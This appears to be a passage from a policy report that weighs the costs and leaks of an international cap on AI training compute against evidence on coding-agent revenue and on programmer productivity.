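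Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training. Under their draft, any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so developers would have to test new ideas on very small models. Such a rule could greatly lengthen the delay, which grows without limit as a falls towards 1 and its logarithm falls towards zero. At a = 1.2, one year's progress would take almost ten years. An effective research ban would nearly stop progress, and most of the cost would then come from that ban.

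A single new idea could suddenly undo years of delay from an otherwise successful ban. According to the 2024 study that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth of ordinary progress. The formula assumes that efficiency rises smoothly, so it leaves out jumps like this.

### Reinforcement learning and longer running time

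One way companies can improve a coding agent without a larger initial training run is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug and training strengthens whatever led to code that passes the tests. Scher and colleagues count this as training and set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement.

The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training exists because of the models already in circulation. By one count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they might be able to stop people from improving them much. The limit still leaves a company some room to train an existing model further on programming, since 10^23 FLOP is about a fortieth of the total compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

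The other way to improve coding ability under a cap is to let a model work longer. An agent that makes five attempts at a repair and tests each one will succeed more often than an agent with the same weights that makes only one. Developers could run the extra attempts on chips they no longer need for giant training runs.

The delay formula ignores the option of running agents longer, which both customers and attackers would have. Coding ability would therefore grow somewhat faster under a cap than the estimates in the table, but customers would pay for every additional attempt. Part of the loss would be higher bills for the same repairs, rather than repairs that no agent can do.

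### Ceilings above and below today's models

The calculation so far assumes that the cap is set at the compute used in the largest current training runs. A higher cap would slow developers only once their runs reached it. If the cap were ten times higher and runs grew fivefold a year, that would take about 1.4 years.

A compute ceiling below the level of the latest training run has a more abrupt effect. Any new model is trained with less compute than the ones it should replace, so nobody has a reason to buy it until better methods make up the difference. If the ceiling is k times smaller than the latest run, and better methods make compute a times more effective each year, this takes ln(k) / ln(a) years. Until then, coding ability improves only through further training of old models and letting models run longer.

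To tell which of these cases applies, a government would need to know how much compute went into the models that firms now use for coding. Figures exist mainly for older or more open models. Scher and colleagues give about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, a freely available OpenAI model. GPT-4 was probably the first model to exceed 10^25 FLOP, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025). There is no reliable public figure for the leading coding models of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

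The compute used in today's largest training runs has to be extrapolated. If it has grown fivefold a year since GPT-4 in 2023, it would now be a little over 10^27 FLOP per run. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the models that do most of the world's coding may be smaller than the largest ones.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collected the ceilings from four proposals for an international agreement: the draft by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), which describes a "Compute Pause Button"; *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues); and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The last two columns show how many years methods would have to improve before a new model trained at the ceiling matched a model trained on 10^27 FLOP today.

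| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Years to catch up, a = 3 | Years to catch up, a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 0 | 0 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 0 | 0 |

The strictest and loosest ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, so a cap on training compute could mean anything from a mild slowdown to years without a better coding model. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling when models near the state of the art used only a few times more compute than it allows, and they say negotiators could change it. Their research restrictions would also keep *a* well below 3, so the wait under their full draft would be much longer than 6.3 years.

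A limit on computing speed may matter more than a ceiling on total compute. Miotti and colleagues also propose a speed limit of 10^19 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would need more than three years to reach the 10^27 FLOP ceiling. In three months it would reach about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of the ceiling. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a developer could reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

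A fixed compute ceiling would not keep ability fixed, either. Barnett argues that governments would have to lower the ceiling whenever better methods made it possible to train dangerous models within it. If they lowered it as fast as efficiency rose, effective compute would stay level. With efficiency tripling each year (a = 3), a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would then fall to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips can do 10^22 FLOP of training in about a week.

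### What a leaky cap protects

To the extent that hacking and coding skill are coupled, better methods reduce both a cap's protection and its cost. With a = 3, a three-year cap leaves both skills about 1.8 years behind where they would have been. With a = 60, the delay is only 0.8 years. If methods improve so quickly that a cap would cost little, it would not hold attackers back for long either. An estimate that uses a high a for the costs and a low one for the benefits, or the reverse, is therefore inconsistent.

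If law-abiding companies obey the cap while a hostile government trains a model in secret, programmers lose just as much but the public gets less protection. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually spot a facility with the power of 10,000 H100 chips, because of its large cooling plant. One with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

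At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, that container could reach their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about four months. A facility with 1,000 chips could train a model with ten times as much compute in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips may be unaccounted for, so a cheat might not have to buy new ones.

The cost of copying an existing capability also keeps falling under a cap. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Each fall in cost lets more groups train a model of a given ability, which they call the access effect. Leaders normally use the same improvements to move ahead. Pilz and colleagues argue that smaller developers catch up in applications where better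 performance stops being useful, and a legal ceiling would narrow the gap in a similar way. A company with a 25th of the compute of a leader at the ceiling would reach it in two years if its compute grew fivefold a year.

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, written for the research organisation RAND, sets out an economic framework for this process. Each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and the gap widens between their number and the number governments would allow to have it. Enforcement gets harder even if the rules stay the same, and may eventually cost more than governments can sustain. Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar measures delay the spread of a capability for a limited time.

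Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with a dangerous hacking skill costs $100 million to train, and a criminal group would pay at most $1 million for one. If better methods cut the cost threefold a year and computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the cost falls about 4.2-fold a year and reaches the group's limit in 3.2 years. A control that doubles the group's training cost would delay that point by only six months, and a tenfold increase would delay it by about 1.6 years.

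A training cap can prevent developers from demonstrating a stronger skill, which an export control on chips cannot do by itself. But the cap has a serious weakness: unless it also slowed improvements in methods, it would do little to make the skills that models such as Mythos Preview have already demonstrated harder to copy.

Sytsma recommends using the delay that controls create to build defences and to restrict the other things an attacker needs, besides the capability itself, to cause harm. There is less to restrict for hacking than for a weapon that requires rare materials, since a hacker may need little more than a computer and a vulnerable target. For cyberattacks, the value of a delay therefore depends largely on how much vulnerable software defenders can fix during it.

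## What coding agents earn

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent about $550 million on AI coding tools in 2024 and about $4 billion in 2025. Its estimate for 2026 is $34 billion. Sales rose while models were improving. A freeze would leave today's tools on sale but remove whatever part of future growth depends on better models.

### Sales from 2024 to 2026

Most available figures cover four products. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex is OpenAI's. Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among models from several suppliers. GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft, came out first.

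Auditors have checked only Anthropic's full-year totals. These come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files with the securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Financial Express (2026) lists the filing's main figures. Half-year figures in such filings are usually not fully audited, so the table marks the 2026 half-year figure as company-stated.

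Anthropic announced the Claude Code figures, which also appear in InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. The Cursor figure comes from press reports. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Bloomberg for Anthropic's third-quarter sales. The estimates for all coding tools come from two Menlo Ventures reports, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) and its successor, *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026).

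| Period | Product | Sales | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All coding tools | $0.55 billion | Estimated |
| 2024 | Anthropic, all products | $0.39 billion | Audited |
| 2025 | All coding tools | $4.0 billion | Estimated |
| 2025 | Anthropic, all products | $4.59 billion | Audited |
| November 2025 | Claude Code | $1 billion run-rate | Company-stated |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | over $2.5 billion run-rate | Company-stated |
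| March 2026 | Cursor | $2 billion run-rate | Reported from unnamed sources |
| January to June 2026 | Anthropic, all products | $16.29 billion | Company-stated |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic, all products | $16.8 billion | Reported by Bloomberg |
| By September 2026 | Claude Code and Codex together | $24.0 billion | Estimated |
| By September 2026 | All other coding tools | $10.1 billion | Estimated |

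Claude Code reached a $1 billion run-rate only in November 2025, so its sales for that year must have been well below $1 billion.

No reliable public revenue figure exists for Codex alone or for GitHub Copilot, but Menlo's data allow a rough upper limit for Copilot. Menlo attributes 96% of coding spending to companies built around AI, which leaves about $1.4 billion for established software companies. If Menlo counts Microsoft as an established company, Copilot earns at most about $1.4 billion.

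That seems low for such a common product. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 technology chiefs at large companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that 74% of the companies used GitHub Copilot. In its own account, *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, the firm calls Copilot the coding leader among enterprises. Menlo's figure and the survey could both be right if most companies hold inexpensive Copilot licences and spend far more on agents from other sellers. Menlo may also undercount Microsoft.

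### What Anthropic's filing adds

The press accounts of Anthropic's filing give no separate figure for coding. Financial Express lists coding, research and analysis among the things customers do with Claude. Most customers pay by usage, and 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces such as Amazon's. A bank could pay Anthropic for millions of requests from its own coding tool, and those payments would not count as Claude Code revenue.

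Claude Code brought in a fairly small share of Anthropic's revenue early in the year. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), so its first-quarter revenue was about $4.7 billion, or $19 billion annualized. Claude Code's run-rate in February was $2.5 billion, roughly an eighth of that. Coding of every kind surely made up a larger share, since Anthropic also sells models to the makers of other coding tools.

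Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Sales rose about 145% from the first quarter to the second and 45% from the second to the third. Third-quarter sales still annualize to $67 billion, nearly fifteen times the audited total for 2025. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic left the space for its own run-rate figure blank in this first version of the S-1.

A government would not want to protect all of this revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

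### How Menlo reached $34 billion

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which gives it an interest in making the market look large. According to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026), Menlo surveyed nearly 400 people who decide on AI purchases at American companies and combined their answers with a "bottom-up" analysis of the market. The people surveyed oversee a little more than $4 billion of AI spending, while Menlo's total for all business AI is $177 billion. Most of the total must therefore rest on the market analysis, whose accuracy depends on what Menlo knows or assumes about each seller.

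For coding, Menlo puts Claude Code and Codex together at $24.0 billion, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. It puts the rest of the market, led by the coding-agent makers Cursor, Cognition and Factory, at $10.1 billion. These add up to $34.1 billion, which presumably differs from Menlo's total because of rounding.

Tully and colleagues at Menlo estimated that businesses spent $12.5 billion in 2025 on model APIs, which let a customer's software send requests to a model for a fee per request. They attributed 40% of that spending, or $5.0 billion, to Anthropic. Anthropic's audited accounts show total worldwide revenue of $4.59 billion that year, including subscriptions and consumer sales. Menlo's estimate for Anthropic was therefore at least 9% too high if it was meant to describe sales over the calendar year.

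It may have been closer to a run-rate, and the same is probably true of the $34 billion. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive $122.7 billion of business spending on AI. Anthropic's sales in the twelve months to September 2026 cannot have exceeded about $36.5 billion. If Menlo's figure covered those twelve months, OpenAI and Google would have received at least $86 billion, more than twice as much as Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with Menlo's market shares, which give Anthropic 55% of API spending and the other two 40% between them. If the figure is an annual run-rate as of September, it fits those shares, because Anthropic's $67 billion is 55% of $122.7 billion.

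The $34 billion is best read as the annual pace coding sales had reached by September. Spending during 2026 could be much lower because sales grew quickly over the year.

The scope of an estimate matters even more than its timing. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four totals for 2025 that the trade press treats as the size of "the AI market", ranging from Menlo's $37 billion to the research company Gartner's $1.478 trillion. Dubach considers each correct within its own scope. Menlo counted American business spending on generative AI, while Gartner counted all AI spending worldwide.

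### Money that passes through Cursor

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 of that to use Claude. Cursor reports $100 of revenue and Anthropic reports $60. Adding the two gives $160, although the customer spent only $100.

Menlo's total for 2025 may contain this error. It includes both $19 billion for applications such as Cursor and $12.5 billion for the model APIs that Tully and colleagues say power those applications. The API figure appears to include payments from application makers to model suppliers, because they weighted their API survey by the size of "each enterprise and startup application".

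Menlo's $34 billion figure for coding may avoid double counting. It combines Claude Code and Codex, which the labs sell directly, with tools from other companies. Cursor's payments to Anthropic would fall in Menlo's separate API category. Adding the coding and API figures together would count that money twice, as would adding Anthropic's total revenue to Cursor's.

Double counting can also distort growth. If the company in the example drops Cursor and pays Anthropic $100 for Claude Code, the sellers' combined revenue falls from $160 to $100, even though the customer still spends $100. Such moves may be common, because model suppliers now compete with the toolmakers that buy from them. Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* treats this competition as a defining change of 2026.

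### How much of this a freeze would remove

A freeze would deprive sellers of whatever customers would have paid for the next model beyond what they pay for current ones. Suppose the next model costs r times as much per token as today's, and a share s of spending moves to it. If customers use the same number of tokens as before, total spending rises by the fraction

s × (r − 1).

Surveys give some idea of s. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 75% of Anthropic's customers were running its newest models, but only 46% of OpenAI's customers were running OpenAI's newest. Many companies kept older models because those worked well enough. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), an earlier survey of 150 technical leaders, found that 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier within the past year, 11% had changed supplier, and 23% had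 done neither. These are shares of customers, and shares of spending could differ.

The price ratio r is harder to estimate. Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 5. If the next model also cost twice as much as the current one, and between 46% and 75% of spending moved to it, $34 billion of coding sales would grow by $16 billion to $26 billion. If the two models cost the same, the formula gives zero growth.

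Anthropic's recent record doesn't support the higher figures. Customers who switched from Fable 5 to the newer Opus 5 for ordinary repairs paid less for nearly the same quality. The benefit of that release went to customers, so revenue would not measure what they would have lost without it.

Better models raise revenue mainly when customers give them more work. Traffic from AI agents on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, according to Menlo, which has also invested in OpenRouter. Agent traffic overtook human traffic in February 2026, after the release of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and has since grown 37-fold.

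The timing suggests that better models caused much of this growth, though new tools built around the models may have contributed. Traffic is also a poor measure of revenue, since freely available models account for 19% of business use but only 4% of spending.

Another approach is to imagine a freeze that began in autumn 2025, just before Opus 4.5. Menlo reports that coding sales grew 7.7-fold in the following year, which implies a starting level of about $4.4 billion. Sales would still have grown under the freeze, because more firms would have adopted existing tools. The table shows the sales that would have been lost under four assumptions about that growth.

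| Growth in coding sales under the freeze | Yearly sales by September 2026 | Sales removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.4 billion | $29.6 billion |
| 65% | $7.3 billion | $26.7 billion |
| 180% | $12.4 billion | $21.6 billion |
| Fivefold | $22.1 billion | $11.9 billion |

The 65% is the increase in spending on language models that companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey expected for 2026. They had expected an 80% increase for 2025, but their spending rose 180%, the figure used in the third case. The last case uses the roughly fivefold growth in human traffic on OpenRouter since February as a proxy for ordinary adoption.

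All three growth rates come from a period when models were improving, so growth under a real freeze might have been slower and the loss larger. But the calculation could also overstate the loss, because it attributes every sale beyond ordinary adoption to better models. Lower prices and better tools around existing models would also have raised sales.

The range of $12 billion to $30 billion is only a rough guide to the sales that one year of new models added. Coding agents became able to finish long tasks with little help that year, and the next year's improvement may not attract as many new customers. Menlo found that 55% of the growth in AI spending came from new budgets, which suggests that the other 45% came from existing budgets for software or labour. Without the new models, companies would probably have spent much of that 45% on other software and staff.

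### Customers who ration their use

Some customers have started to limit their spending on coding agents. Uber, for example, set a monthly limit for each tool. Agents give customers more reason to set such limits because one programmer can run up charges for many background tasks at once. Gartner cites this as one reason spending per developer is rising.

Payment data suggest that buyers became more careful about AI spending in the second half of 2026. Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for more than 85,000 businesses, found that 55.9% of businesses paid for AI in September but that spending on tokens had not grown in August or September, according to Big Technology. Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* describes customers who use more AI at lower cost and so bring model companies less revenue.

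Ramp's finding may still be consistent with Anthropic's 45% growth in the third quarter. If sales rose sharply in June and July and then levelled off, the quarter's total would still be far above the previous one. Ramp's data may also miss many of the largest buyers. Anthropic earns about a quarter of its revenue from five customers and sells nearly half of its services through cloud marketplaces, and large firms may not pay those marketplaces through Ramp.

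Rationing weakens the case that a freeze would cost sellers $20 billion or more a year in lost growth, because a company with a fixed budget will not spend more when a better model appears. Its programmers could still benefit, though. Suppose a company allows each programmer $500 a month, and a new model completes a typical repair for $5 instead of $10. Each programmer then gets 100 repairs a month instead of 50. A freeze would prevent the extra 50 repairs without changing the seller's revenue.

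If a company stops paying at $500, its managers probably doubt that the next repair is worth its price. Or they may be unable to tell, since it is hard to measure what a programmer does with an agent. In either case, it would be a mistake to estimate the cost of a cap on AI coding ability by projecting the growth of early 2026 far into the future.

### Contracts for computing power

Anthropic has signed contracts that make sense only if its sales keep growing. Kahawatungu totals the contracts named in the S-1 at roughly $637 billion. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments at about $800 billion, and the Greek business site newmoney puts them at more than $800 billion in *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Even the lowest figure is more than nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

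Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, into 2029. Without knowing when Anthropic may cancel, nobody can say how much of either amount it would owe if a cap reduced its need for computing power.

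Under a freeze, the first financial pressure on Anthropic would come from its SpaceXAI contract. The contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If a freeze held Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter level of about $5.6 billion a month, the contract would take 55% of it. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough to pay SpaceXAI's full monthly charge for about three and a half years.

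A freeze would also reduce Anthropic's costs. In the second quarter, the company earned $974 million of operating income on $11.56 billion of revenue, or about 8%, after paying for research on new models and for running existing ones. Menlo estimates that the industry earns $1.70 from AI sales for every dollar it spends developing models, which implies development spending of about $104 billion. Companies would still run smaller experiments under a freeze, but they could save some of that money or spend it on serving customers.

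The contract values greatly overstate what the economy as a whole could lose from a freeze. If Anthropic pays SpaceXAI for chips it no longer needs, Anthropic's shareholders lose and SpaceXAI's gain. The country loses only if the chips sit idle or do less valuable work. Many could serve coding customers instead, though those already limiting their use might not want the extra capacity unless the price fell.

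The risk to existing services is more serious. If Anthropic could not meet its commitments and had to cut back, customers might lose coding agents that the freeze was supposed to leave alone. A government could reduce that risk by announcing a cap before companies sign further contracts. Much of the capacity Anthropic has promised to buy from Amazon is for the 2030s. If Amazon has not yet built it, cancelling it would free the chips and electricity for other uses.

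## What coding agents do for programmers' output

Sales figures measure what companies pay for coding agents, but not how much more software they get. Researchers have studied the effect on output since 2022. Their results range from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to coding activity almost tripling.

Nearly all of these studies compared programmers who have AI with programmers who don't. That comparison is suited to estimating the cost of a rollback, but the cost of a freeze depends on how much better the next agents would have been.

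### Early experiments

In 2022 GitHub Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested it in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) by asking 95 programmers to write a small web server and giving Copilot to a randomly chosen group. That group took about 56% less time than the rest, though the 95% confidence interval was 21% to 89%. Everyone started from scratch, so nobody had to understand a large existing product or wait for a colleague's approval.

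Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied the rollout of an AI coding assistant in ordinary work at three technology companies, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*. The study covered almost 5,000 programmers, and those who got access first were chosen at random. The assistant raised the number of pull requests by about 26%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before it is merged into the product.

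By contrast, AI slowed developers down in a trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time they save.

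### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to join. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR they held back certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

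In a hypothetical example, a developer has eight ordinary jobs that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 hours with AI. She also has two jobs that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts her total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If she submits only the ordinary jobs, the trial records a saving of 10%. One of METR's developers admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

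The 50% may exaggerate what AI is worth to her. If she would have skipped one of the long jobs rather than spend 20 hours on it, her gain from AI is the value of that job minus the two hours it took, not 18 saved hours. Some of METR's developers did choose different tasks once they had agents.

Developers can apparently tell, to some extent, which tasks AI will speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speedup across all submitted tasks and a 12% speedup on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Holding back such tasks from the experiment would therefore lower the measured average. But if the missing tasks resembled the 12% group, adding them would not raise the average much. For a large increase, they would need to be more like the 20-hour jobs in the example.

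METR also had trouble timing the work. Some developers ran several agents at once or switched to unrelated work while an agent ran, so the hours they reported for one task could include time spent on another. METR is considering other designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments.

### A company that set out to double its output

Researchers can follow programmers as they adopt AI, which avoids asking anyone to give it up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software, using data on 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during that period. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limiting their use, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged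 pull requests per engineer within a year.

The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise might have happened anyway. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their preferred model is

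log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month effect + 0.11 × (1 if the developer uses AI, otherwise 0) + 0.025 × log(1 + lines AI has already written for the developer).

The month effect absorbs anything that changed for the whole company at once. At April 2026 levels of use, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, and e^0.38 is 1.46, so the main estimate is a gain of 46%. Most of it comes from the last term, meaning that developers who had used AI more had gained more. But productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster, so He and colleagues treat this term as an association, not as proof that practice caused the gain.

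Other methods give smaller gains. Two estimators designed for cases where people adopt at different times give average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these estimators attribute the company's steep rise in early 2026 to the time period instead of to AI, and so understate an effect that grows with use. Their argument is plausible, but the size of the gain remains much less certain than its direction.

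The developers don't seem to have gamed the public target, for instance by splitting one change into two pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure what the additional features were worth to customers.

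Adopting AI also raised output more in newer projects, by 44% in those the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. The slowdown in METR's first trial likewise occurred on mature code. A bank or ministry whose main systems are decades old may therefore gain much less than this company, which He and colleagues regard as an unusually favourable case.

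### From code written to software released

Pull requests are an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also tracked later stages of the work, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They studied autocomplete in 2022 and two kinds of agent in 2025: supervised agents, which work alongside the programmer, and independent agents, which work on a task alone and return a pull request. They compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

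The table gives the percentage increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version that a project issues to its users. The totals use unrounded figures.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
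| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured | 30 |

The widely quoted 180% gain is the total for commits. It adds up estimates for different people in different years, so no single group of developers increased its commits by 180%. The total for releases leaves out any effect of independent agents, which Demirer and colleagues could not isolate.

The averages also give a developer who rarely writes code the same weight as one who writes code all day. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had been making 0.4 commits a week, but by 62% among the most active quarter, who had been making about 21. Weighting each quarter by its earlier commits gives an increase of roughly 70% instead of 109%. The weighted figure is more relevant to an economy because busy developers write most of the code.

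Some of the increase may have nothing to do with AI, since people tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a software-packaging tool that does not use AI. Commits were still 23% higher months after developers adopted it. Even if all of that came from busy periods, most of the 109% would remain. The 20% increase in releases looks less certain. It was 29% for Claude Code alone, but close to zero for Codex and Copilot's supervised agent.

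Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) also studied GitHub but found a much smaller effect. In *Who is using AI to code?*, they trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the Python programming language and ran it on more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States and raised quarterly output by 3.6%. This is the gain at the average level of use, which includes people who used AI little or not at all, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured people who had just adopted a tool. That difference seems too small to explain the whole gap between 3.6% and 180%, so the choice of method probably matters too.

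### Why the gain shrinks

AI has helped most with writing code, which is only part of making software. Suppose a feature takes ten hours, with four spent writing code and six spent agreeing on the feature, reviewing it and testing it. If an agent makes the writing ten times faster, the feature takes 6.4 hours and the team can finish 56% more features in the same time. If the agent wrote the code instantly, the increase would be only 67%.

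Demirer and colleagues formalise this with a chain of six stages, running from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the output of one stage rises by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage rises by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

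Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the previous one, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more output from the previous stage can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete results is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. A σ this far below 1 means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula to that increase five times in a row predicts 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. Even with unlimited lines of code, it would predict only 9.4% more. By this formula, autocomplete had already brought nearly all the benefit available from faster typing, and a better AI model would add little unless it also helped with later stages. Agents seem to help with those stages, since they raised releases by about 20%.

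The model is simple, with two adjustable numbers that Demirer and colleagues fitted to five results. It also assumes that programmers do not use the time they save on writing code to review code, though many surely would.

Release counts are also imperfect because they don't reflect how much each release contains. A team that issues a new version every Friday makes the same number of releases however many features it adds, so some of the apparent shrinkage could come from using release counts to measure output.

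He et al. provide the clearest evidence on the review stage. Pull requests at their company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company responded mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. AI-written changes still took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable changes by the same author.

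Relaxing human review could let more mistakes through, which would make some of the measured output worthless. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures detect only problems that appear quickly, so they would miss code that works today but is hard to modify in two years.

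Testing raises similar doubts. An agent can run a project's tests in minutes, but passing them shows only that the program works in the cases somebody thought to test. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold at the company, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and his colleagues cannot tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. If many were new, part of the increase in output came from fixing AI's mistakes.

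Teams also have to decide what to build, divide up the work and make sure that separate changes fit together. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) found that programmers with Copilot shifted their effort from project management towards coding. This could be efficient if AI lets one person finish a job that used to require several. It could also delay releases if the management work still needs doing and nobody has time for it.

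Finally, someone has to want the software. Demirer and colleagues tracked new products in Apple's and Google's app stores and the Chrome browser's extension store. New apps for Apple devices rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Google's app store had been shrinking, but new apps there recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 a month.

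Total use of new products did not rise with their number. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads (ratings, for Apple) that each month's new products received in their first three months, and found the totals flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have more attention to give to apps. Either way, doubling the number of apps did not double their value to the public.

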